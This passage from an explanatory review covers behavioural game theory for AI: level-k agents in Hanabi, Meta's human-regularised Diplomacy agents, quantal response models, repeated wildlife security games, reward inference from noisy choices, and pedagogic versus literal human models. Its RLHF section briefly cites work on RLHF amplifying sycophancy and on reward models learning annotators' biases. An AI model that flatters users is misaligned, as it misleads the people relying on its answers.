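| Other-play | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels together | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Level-k, all levels together | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Level-k together, with a final response to all levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |

Other-play, the earlier method from Hu and colleagues, prevents arbitrary codes by using symmetries of the game, such as its interchangeable colours. It works well between separately trained copies but poorly with the human-like bot.

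Better scores with the bot don't mean that people reason in levels. When all levels were trained together, each level up to level-5 scored better than the one below, although people in experiments usually seem to be level-1 or level-2. The levels may help simply because they discourage private codes. The bot is also an imperfect substitute for people, who can adapt to an unfamiliar partner during a game.

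### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need allies to win. All players move at once, and an AI that plays in ways people don't expect may fail to get their cooperation. Researchers at Meta therefore trained a network to imitate recorded human games, then let their AI depart from the network's predictions of human play only when the expected benefit was large enough.

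The method extends the derivation of quantal response in which people give up some payoff in return for less precise choices. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, write the general form as expected payoff minus a penalty on the player's strategy. For Diplomacy, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the AI's policy P and the human policy τ. The AI maximises

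Σ P(a)u(a) − KL(P‖τ)/λ, where KL(P‖τ) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/τ(a)).

The solution is

P(a) = τ(a) exp(λu(a)) / Σ τ(b) exp(λu(b)).

If τ gives all n options the same probability, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy of P. The log n is a constant, so the solution is the ordinary logit rule. The logit rule is therefore the special case in which people would choose at random if payoffs didn't matter. With a human policy in place of random choice, λ = 0 gives pure imitation, and a very large λ gives the best response among moves that people sometimes make. (The Diplomacy papers use λ for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse of λ here.)

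A human default also removes the problem of duplicated options. If a modeller splits yielding into braking and lifting off the accelerator, the two options share the observed frequency of yielding, so the total predicted frequency of yielding stays the same.

But the default already reflects people's response to payoffs. Suppose recordings show that 5% of drivers go when a car has committed to going. With λ = 0.2 and a crash payoff of −10, the formula reduces this to 0.7%, which is a bad prediction if the 5% is accurate. The formula is more useful when the imitation network makes mistakes that people would avoid, or when the aim is to play better than the average person without becoming unpredictable.

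Jacob, Wu and colleagues tested both uses in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). In chess and Go, adding search with the penalty made a system stronger and better at predicting human moves than imitation alone. In a version of Diplomacy without messages, the same method predicted human moves about as well as imitation alone and played much better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the method to train Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Diplodocus allows for players who depart from the human policy by different amounts. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, its two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents.

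Cicero, another Meta system from 2022, combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiated with the other players. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its score depended on both negotiation and planning, so we can't tell from the result how much the penalty contributed. The Hanabi agents never played with live people, so the Diplomacy results are stronger evidence that a model of human play can help an AI in long interactions with people.

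### An equilibrium that is easier to compute

Some behavioural models are attractive because computers can solve them. No known method finds a Nash equilibrium efficiently in every game, even with two players, and adding noise alone doesn't fix this. QRE becomes easy to compute with enough noise, but the amount needed depends on the game's payoffs and number of actions.

Mazumdar and colleagues solve this by adding risk aversion. In their risk-averse QRE, each player imagines an adversary who can make things worse for them by changing what the other players do, but who is penalised for moving away from those players' actual behaviour. The penalty is smaller for more risk-averse players.

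Each player's payoffs now enter a contest with that player's own imaginary adversary, and such two-sided contests are much easier to solve. The other players' real behaviour matters only through the penalty. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that standard learning algorithms can find an equilibrium efficiently if risk aversion and noise satisfy a simple condition that doesn't depend on the payoffs. The result covers games with any number of players, and Markov games with a fixed number of steps.

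A model can be easy to compute and still not describe people accurately. Mazumdar and colleagues also showed that risk-averse QRE can reproduce average human play to within 1% in 13 games, including the twelve from Selten and Chmura, with parameters for which the model is easy to compute. But each player has one parameter for risk aversion and another for noise, so the model has four parameters to fit two frequencies in each game. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence for combining risk aversion with noise, because they tested their models on games that were not used to fit them.

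### When people learn

Feedback can change people's choices in ways other than raising λ. In the matching-pennies experiment that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, the estimated λ fell before it rose. In Nagel's beauty contest, guesses fell mainly because players started from a lower number each round. Fitting a model with the average level-0 guess fixed at 50 would have wrongly shown a rise in k.

People's beliefs can change too. Drivers who learn that an AI car always brakes will go more often even if their λ stays the same, so refitting only λ would miss what they learned.

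An AI that updates its model of people also has the problem that its own actions determine what data it gets. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied this in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using a security game that lasted several weeks. Online participants played poachers in a park with 25 areas, nine of which had a ranger at any time. A map showed the chance that each area was guarded, and players chose where to set a snare. Each algorithm that planned the patrols faced its own group for five rounds, and about 38 people in each group completed all five.

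In the first round, every group faced the same plan, which protects against the worst possible attack and needs no model of people. After each round, the planners updated their models and produced new patrols. Three of them used versions of SUQR, the quantal model from the one-shot security experiments that scores each target with a weighted sum. The fourth, SHARP, was the researchers' new model. The table compares them with repeating the worst-case plan, in one park where animals gathered near the centre and another where they gathered near the edges:

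| Planner | Round 2 | Rounds 3–5 | Total after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUQR with one set of weights | Worse | Better from round 3 in the first park and from round 4 in the second | Ahead only in the first park |
| SUQR with separate weights for each attack | Worse | Worst overall | Behind |
| SUQR planning for the worst earlier estimate | Worse | Better in rounds 4 and 5 in the first park | Behind |
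| SHARP | Better | Better | Ahead |

The early losses were large. In the second park, SUQR with one set of weights scored −5.26 in round 2, while the worst-case plan scored −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. The planner with separate weights for each attack did worst overall, although it was the basis of PAWS, a system for protecting wildlife.

Kar and colleagues trace the losses to the narrow range of guard probabilities in the first plan. Players' choices showed how they reacted to those probabilities but revealed little about how they would react to others. The planners then moved the rangers and had to predict reactions they had never observed. More data from the same plan would not have helped much. The simplest SUQR planner improved as later rounds covered a wider range.

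SHARP differs from SUQR in three ways. First, it lets people misjudge the chance of being caught. When Kar and colleagues fitted the original SUQR to the first-round data, it implied that players preferred well-guarded areas, although they avoided the most heavily guarded ones. The data made more sense if players underestimated low and medium chances of being caught and overestimated high ones. All three SUQR planners in the table also had this correction, so it can't explain SHARP's advantage over them.

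Second, SHARP tracks success and failure. On average, 75% of players who succeeded chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% of those who failed. SHARP scores each type of target in each round as

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

and averages the scores over the rounds. A high average makes similar targets more attractive in the next prediction. For targets unlike any that players have faced, SHARP estimates the score from the five most similar ones.

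Third, SHARP relies less on these scores when it has little data. Their influence is 1/4 after the first round, 1/3 after the second, 1/2 after the third and 1 after the fourth. A version that gave them full influence from the start did better than SUQR with one set of weights, but worse than full SHARP.

The reaction to success is odd because players already knew the chance that each area was guarded. Getting caught was mostly bad luck, so they could learn little from it about the next round. Some of the difference may arise because people who prefer lightly guarded areas succeed more often, and may choose such areas again whatever happened last time. But if success does change their choices, a rising or falling λ can't represent it, because λ affects all areas in the same way while experience makes particular areas more or less attractive.

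*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the study with new online experiments on the effect of past success and failure. It also reports that SHARP did better than the other models in tests with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia. A more general model of learning from rewards did poorly compared with SHARP, so a model that allows for feedback must also capture how people apply it to new choices.

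## Can an AI infer what people want by treating their choices as noisy?

An AI can use people's mistakes to infer how much they want something, because the worse an option is for people, the less often they choose it. This works well when the mistakes follow the logit rule, but when they have another cause, such as short-sightedness, the AI can become confident of the wrong answer.

### From choices back to payoffs

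Most of the models so far predict choices from known payoffs. An AI can instead infer payoffs from observed choices by assuming that the choices follow the logit rule and looking for payoffs that would make them likely. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or reward inference.

Suppose a robot offers its user tea or coffee every morning. It starts with three equally likely possibilities: tea is worth 2 more to the user than coffee, tea is worth 0.5 more, or coffee is worth 0.5 more. With λ = 1, the user would choose tea 88%, 62% or 38% of the time respectively. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability it gives to the observed choices, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

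| Possibility | At the start | After one tea | After nine teas and one coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is worth 2 more | 33% | 47% | 88% |
| Tea is worth 0.5 more | 33% | 33% | 12% |
| Coffee is worth 0.5 more | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |

The robot can also work backwards from the frequencies. Rearranging the logit rule gives

u(tea) − u(coffee) = log(P(tea) / P(coffee)) / λ.

If the user chooses tea 90% of the time, the difference between the two payoffs is log 9 / λ, or about 2.2/λ. The AI can infer only this difference, because adding the same amount to both payoffs doesn't change how often the user chooses tea.

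The AI also can't separate λ from the size of the payoffs by observing choices. A user with λ = 1 who values tea at 2.2 more than coffee behaves like one with λ = 2 who values it at 1.1 more. Doubling λ and halving every payoff never changes the choices, so a careless person with a strong preference looks the same as a careful person with a mild one. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, prove this for zero-sum games in which both players follow a QRE. They fix the overall size of the payoffs in advance. If the assumed size is wrong, the inferred payoffs are all wrong by the same factor, but their relative sizes are still right.

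That is enough for a robot that only has to decide which drink to make, but not for one that has to decide whether the user likes tea enough to justify a trip to the shop, or whose preference should win when two users disagree. If the robot uses one fixed λ for everyone, the user who chooses more carefully will seem to have stronger preferences.

The robot can find the scale by changing a payoff by a known amount. Suppose it takes 50 cents off the price of coffee, and the user goes from choosing tea 90% of the time to 75%. The log of the odds halves, from 2.2 to 1.1, so 50 cents is worth half of the original preference. Tea is therefore worth a dollar more than coffee at the original prices, and λ is 2.2 per dollar. This assumes that λ stays the same when the price changes. Zhu and colleagues found that noise varies a lot between games even when the payoff difference doesn't, so an AI that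 uses one λ for easy and hard decisions may get the relative sizes of preferences wrong too.

### Learning from comparisons

Chatbot developers use the same rule with two options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score that accounts for those comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

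P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Here r is the score. This is the logit rule with λ = 1, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the training as maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which real preferences violate this model, including differences between annotators. If 75% of comparisons favour response A, the model implies that everyone modestly prefers A, but three quarters of the annotators may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B. Comparisons of two responses at a time can't identify such groups.

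Preferences can also be circular. In an example constructed for *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), people prefer response b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The responses fall into two groups, and the best-fitting scores favour one group even though the average log-odds of the preferences favour the other.

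A fixed λ also treats every comparison as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers λ for comparisons that look biased. One of its examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

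Suppose three of four annotators make this mistake. With λ = 1 for everyone, the wrong answer scores 1.1 higher than the right one. Lowering λ to 0.1 for the three mistaken comparisons treats them as little better than guesses, and the right answer then scores 1.6 higher. In Horter and colleagues' tests, biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one in the training data. Models trained with the adjusted λ still preferred biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it.

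The adjustment relies on another language model to spot the bias. The test questions came from datasets designed to elicit known biases, and the researchers simulated the annotators' mistakes. On questions without an agreed answer, such a model could discount opinions that are merely unusual.

### Why noise can help

A user who never made mistakes would choose tea every morning whether it was worth 2 more than coffee or 0.5 more. However long the robot watched, perfect choices between these two fixed options would show only that the user prefers tea. If the user sometimes chose coffee by mistake, the robot could use the error rate to estimate how much more the user values tea.

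Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. In some two-option problems, a perfectly rational person's choices carry no information about which of many possible reward functions the person has, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify it completely. The proof assumes that the AI knows λ and sees the exact probabilities. In practice, the AI has to estimate those probabilities from many choices.

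Too much noise also makes choices uninformative, because someone who chooses at random reveals nothing about their preferences. With two options and a known λ, the information one choice provides about the size of a preference is λ²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better option. For a preference of a given size, this is highest when the person chooses the worse option about 8% of the time.

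*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still finding out what they like. If a learner's average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks over time, an observer is guaranteed to learn only which option is best. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, it keeps trying worse options at rates that depend on their value, so an observer who knows λ and the sum of the rewards can recover the reward of every option.

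In games, perfect play may reveal even less. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that all-zero payoffs are compatible with any Nash equilibrium, since no player could gain by changing strategy. Under QRE, players with nothing at stake would choose every option equally often, so all-zero payoffs can explain only uniformly random play.

Even so, the choice frequencies in a single QRE give only m + n − 2 equations when the players have m and n options, or four equations when each player has three options. A zero-sum game of that size has nine payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) therefore assumes that payoffs depend on a small number of features, and gives the condition under which the equations determine the features' weights. The inference also depends on assuming that errors take the logit form. Haile and colleagues showed that if errors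 can take any form, the choices in one game are consistent with any payoffs.

### Learning a follower's payoffs

An AI that moves first can get more equations by varying its own move. At the merge, suppose the car knows that λ = 0.2 but doesn't know the driver's payoffs. When the car commits to going, 12% of drivers go too, so the driver's payoff from going minus the payoff from yielding is log(0.12/0.88)/0.2, or about −10. When the car commits to yielding, 60% of drivers go, so the difference is log(0.6/0.4)/0.2, or about 2. The car has now inferred both payoff differences in the driver's half of the table.

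In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that this works in general. If the leader has m options and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m different commitments are enough to recover every payoff difference that affects the follower's choices, however many options the follower has. If the leader sees only one choice at a time, the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to m divided by the probability of the follower's least likely choice.

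A driver who never made mistakes would always yield after the first commitment and go after the second, so the car would learn only which action the driver prefers in each case, not how strongly. The car could learn more by committing to go with different probabilities until it found the one at which the driver switches, 1/6. It could then infer that a crash is five times as bad for the driver as going first is good. But in larger games, finding all such switching points can take a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

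Mistakes also reveal the value of options that a perfect follower would never choose. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one of the follower's options always pays 0.9 and the other always pays 1. The leader also has two options:

| | Follower takes 0.9 | Follower takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first option** | 100 | 0.9 |
| **Leader's second option** | −99 | 1.1 |

The numbers are the leader's payoffs. Against a perfect follower, the second option is better by 0.2. With λ = 7.6, an estimate from earlier experiments, the follower takes the worse option 32% of the time, and the leader earns about 32 from its first option and loses about 31 from its second. A leader that had only met perfect followers could not tell that the follower's two payoffs were so close.

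These results take λ as given, and they depend on people making mistakes often enough for the mistakes to be counted. If λ were 0.5 at the merge, drivers would go against a committed car less than once in 100 times, and the car would need many hundreds of merges to estimate the payoff difference well. Wu and colleagues tested their method only on simulated followers, in some cases with ten million responses. When a follower almost always makes the same choice, their method has the leader mix its options to bring the follower's payoffs closer together. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* has the leader choose each move for the information it should provide, or weigh that information against what the leader loses by making the move. At a real merge, choosing a move for its information could be dangerous.

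### When the errors aren't noise

People make many mistakes that don't follow the logit rule. They overlook distant consequences, overestimate their control over chance, or exaggerate their actions to teach the system. To see how much such mistakes affect inference, Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and had an AI infer their rewards. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the AI's inferences about real people.

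An AI that assumed Boltzmann rationality when the simulated person had a different bias could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one example, a person can walk to a nearby prize or a more distant one. A person who looks at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant prize and takes the nearby one. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby prize is worth about as much as the distant one, or more. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the AI treats each new choice as further evidence for the same wrong conclusion.

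The same short-sightedness was useful when the AI knew about it. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The AI learned almost nothing, and gave the true reward function an average probability of 25%, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the average probability rose to 50%. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily.)

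Even an inexact model of the bias could help the AI. In many cases, an AI that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An AI that represented short-sightedness with the wrong formula also did better.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error can cause a large one when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake. In that setting, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour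 only at the actions that happen to be in the data, and real biases are unlikely to be concentrated on exactly those actions.

Hong and colleagues then gave conditions under which the error stays bounded. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones, π the person's policy and π̂ the AI's model of it. The bound is

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π‖π̂).

The left side is the squared error in the reward. The right side measures how far the model is from the person's behaviour in the situations the person meets. The bound needs two conditions:

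- **Identifiability:** exactly one reward function fits the data best.
- **Strong log-concavity:** the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. An action that becomes less likely as a reward rises then can't become more likely again as it rises further.

For a logit choice between two options, the curvature is λ²P(1 − P), which also measures how informative a choice is. When people almost never make mistakes, c is close to zero and the bound is useless. Noise therefore makes the inference more robust as well as more informative, unless the person chooses almost at random.

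The bound can also be very loose. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 98% of an immediate one, while the AI assumes 99%. With four actions and rewards no larger than 1, Hong and colleagues' formula for this bias guarantees only that the divergence is below 400, a limit so high that it provides almost no information about the reward.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In simulations with several biases, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the AI's model of the players from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate them, the AI's estimate of the landing pad's position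 steadily improved, though this was the only number it had to infer.

### Why another proof is so pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved a much more pessimistic result. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking, with about 0.5 for unrelated rankings. An arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can lead the AI to infer a reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the true one. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, including Boltzmann rationality.

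The tea drinker shows how this can happen. With λ = 1, a user who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and one who values coffee at 0.01 more chooses tea 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This reversal is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure, but it is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure because the payoff difference has changed by only 0.02.

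Skalse and Abate have a good reason for ignoring the size of reward differences. An AI that optimises a reward function will follow its ranking however small the differences are, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change what the AI does. Misjudging λ alone is therefore harmless by their measure, because it only rescales the rewards. But if the user hardly cares which drink arrives, the reversed ranking does the user little harm.

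Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 95% of an immediate one. For that person, a reward of 100 now and a penalty of about 105.26 at the next step cancel out. The true reward function could contain such pairs of any size without affecting the person's choices. An AI that assumes 96% would instead count the same pair as a net loss of about 1, and with a large enough pair, this loss would outweigh everything else in the reward function. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can therefore lead to a distance of at least 0.5. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

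The positive and negative results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes hidden deals of this kind. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases and that log-concavity is an opaque condition. Their own analysis covers the worst case, in which one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if inference works for nearly all the others. They acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions, or asking what happens with high probability, could give better results.

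A designer therefore has more reason to trust the method when the unknown part of the reward is a few numbers that clearly affect behaviour, such as the coordinates of a landing pad. If the reward could be almost any function of the situation, even a very good model of human error doesn't guarantee that the AI will infer what people want.

### A test with known answers

Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, found a way to test preference estimates on real choices. Online workers played 24 three-option games once each, for payoffs of up to 100 points. The workers saw only the points. Afterwards, the researchers rewrote each payoff as units of an imaginary good worth v points each, plus a payment. With v = 20, for example, 60 points could be two units and a payment of 20. Each model had to estimate v from the units, the payments and the workers'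 choices.

The payments play the same role as the discount on coffee. Without them, v and λ would appear only as a product. When Chui and colleagues set the payments to zero, the estimates were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

They tested five values of v, with 25 ways of dividing up the payoffs for each. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value:

| Model | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
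|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE with some random players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level-0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| QRE with payoff-sensitive level-0 | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level-0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Payoff-sensitive level-0 only | 13% | 12% | 12% |

Nash equilibrium did worst by far at the lower values, even though the researchers allowed it a little noise so that one unexpected choice couldn't rule out every value of v. QRE did much better, but its error was still about twice the best model's.

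The payoff-sensitive level-0 players follow a noisy version of Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-0 rule, which uses features such as an option's best and worst payoffs. Their choices depend on v and so give information about it, unlike random players' choices. Adding random players to QRE made its estimates much worse at low values, possibly because the model can attribute informative choices to random play.

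Once level-0 players responded to payoffs, it made little difference whether the remaining players followed QRE or a cognitive hierarchy. Chui and colleagues then used half of the games to predict the workers' average earnings in the other half. Those two models also did best on this test, with errors of 7–12%, while Nash equilibrium's error was 30% at v = 80 and 1,681% at v = 5.

In this experiment, the models that predicted behaviour best also gave the best estimates of v, although better prediction doesn't always mean better inference. The task was easier than inferring what someone wants in everyday life because every worker had the same v by design, the models already included how payoffs depended on v, and v was the only unknown in the payoffs.

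## How many steps of reasoning should an assistant assume in the person it helps?

When an assistant has little information about its user, it is safer to assume that the user is just pursuing a goal than that the user is trying to teach it. Assuming that the user is teaching can work much better, but the best evidence for this comes from tasks in which people can see and correct what the machine has inferred.

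Most methods for inferring goals assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. This can be a poor assumption in an assistance game, where only the human knows the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that people in such a game can do worse by acting as they would alone than by choosing actions that show the robot what they want.

### From pursuing a goal to teaching it

Researchers describe the possibilities with a hierarchy much like level-k reasoning, except that the lowest level pursues a goal instead of choosing at random:

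1. The **literal human** pursues the goal, usually with logit errors, and ignores the fact that a robot is learning.
2. The **literal robot** infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
3. The **pedagogic human** chooses actions that help the literal robot infer the goal.
4. The **pragmatic robot** infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach the same place by the grass or the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

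Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. The literal robot raises the probability to 67%, because people also use the pavement when they don't have to. The pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because it assumes the person is teaching it and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed.

Papers number these roles differently. In the two papers that disagree most directly, R1 even stands for different robots:

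| Role | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fisac |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | H0 | H0 |
| Literal robot | R0 | R1 |
| Pedagogic human | H1 | H2 |
| Pragmatic robot | R1 | R3 |

### Which mismatch is worse?

To put numbers on the grass example, suppose the robot now has an errand of its own. A shortcut across the grass gains 4 if the grass is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't. The pavement is worth 0, and asking first costs 1. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot does best to ask, while the pragmatic robot sees no need to. The average payoffs, which human and robot share, are:

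| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human** | 1.25 | 1 |
| **Pedagogic human** | 1.5 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, although some may tie. Write U(H, R) for the payoff of human H with robot R, using their numbering. The proof takes three lines:

- R1 is the best response to H1, so U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
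- H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
- R0 is the best response to H0, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

A pragmatic robot with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The proof requires each robot to respond optimally to the human it assumes, but the pedagogic human can make mistakes, as long as teaching the literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it.

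The ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, though, because it compares different robots paired with different people, and a designer chooses only the robot. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot scores 0.25 lower than the literal robot if the person is literal, and 0.5 higher if the person is pedagogic. The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The ranking does guarantee that the literal robot has the better worst case, which here is 1.25, compared with 1 for the pragmatic robot.

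### A test on sixty people

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had gathered for *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours could be safe or make them lose 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions, and the participants knew which colours were safe. One group earned only the points they scored themselves. The other group also earned the points a second person scored on a different grid after watching them.

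People acted differently when they were teaching. They took routes through several safe colours and often looped back, revisiting squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the other group. Both groups still won about the same number of points on their own grids. Ho and colleagues also found that a standard learning algorithm, with no model of teaching, inferred the rewards better from the teaching group's demonstrations than from the other group's.

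Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot's best guess was the true reward function. As the ranking predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot even when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant.

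In theory, the pragmatic robot should do better with teachers, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated pedagogic humans. Real teachers must therefore have behaved differently from the model, partly because some hardly taught at all. The pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. The group had about 30 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to 85%. In the other group, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7%.

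When 30% of the simulated teachers acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles these departures better.

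People also differ in how deeply they reason when they interpret language. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) found that a model in which people reason to different depths predicted their choices better than one in which everyone reasons to the same depth.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of teachers, but its inferences did not improve. In this model, each action has some chance of being pedagogic and is otherwise literal. With even odds, it described the teaching group far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model.

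They explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations, which works equally well with drinks in place of their abstract symbols. A robot watches a user who wants either tea or coffee and who begins by taking the tea tin, filling the kettle or taking the coffee tin. The user wanted tea three times and coffee six times. The robot has two models to choose from, which differ only in what they predict when the user wants coffee:

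| | Tea tin | Kettle | Coffee tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea, observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee, observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wanted tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wanted coffee, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine actions four times as likely as model B does. But suppose the robot has to infer the drink from the action, starting from even odds. Either tin gives the answer away under both models, so only the kettle matters. Model A then leaves the odds even, while model B gives coffee a probability of 2/3. The user filled the kettle once for tea and twice for coffee, so the probability each model assigns to the three true drinks is

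model A: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

model B: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148.

The model that predicts behaviour worse therefore infers goals better. (Milli and Dragan print one factor of 2/3 too many for model B, which would reverse the result, but their nine observations give 0.148.)

The robot's starting odds cause the problem in this example. The user wanted coffee twice as often as tea, but the starting odds didn't reflect that, and model B's mistake about the kettle happens to compensate. With the right starting odds, model A scores 0.148 and model B only 0.128. Correct starting odds don't always solve the problem, however. When both models are wrong, one can predict better by capturing details unrelated to the goal, such as which hand the user reaches with, and still be worse at telling the goals apart. A designer should therefore test a human model on the inferences it produces as well as on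 its predictions.

### The case for expecting to be taught

The hierarchy can continue past the pragmatic robot, since people could adapt to that robot too, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for the point where this adjustment ends. In a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, the human chooses noisily among actions, taking into account what the robot will learn from each, and the robot interprets the actions exactly as the human expects. The human wants to get the task done, so they teach the robot only to the extent that knowing more makes it more useful.

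They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where the robot had to work out which of four recipes the human wanted. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal:

| Human's λ | Literal human and literal robot | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Infinite | 71% | 100% |

Both columns show matched pairs, in which the robot's assumption about the human is correct. The results therefore show how much a team could gain if both sides moved up the hierarchy together, but not what happens if only the robot does. The simulated human also knows what the robot believes. Even then, there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, if a person has a red button and a blue button for requesting objects of those colours, a code in which each button means the other colour is also an equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues expect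 people to settle on the obvious code, but they didn't test this with people.

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac made a stronger case against the literal robot. In their game, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

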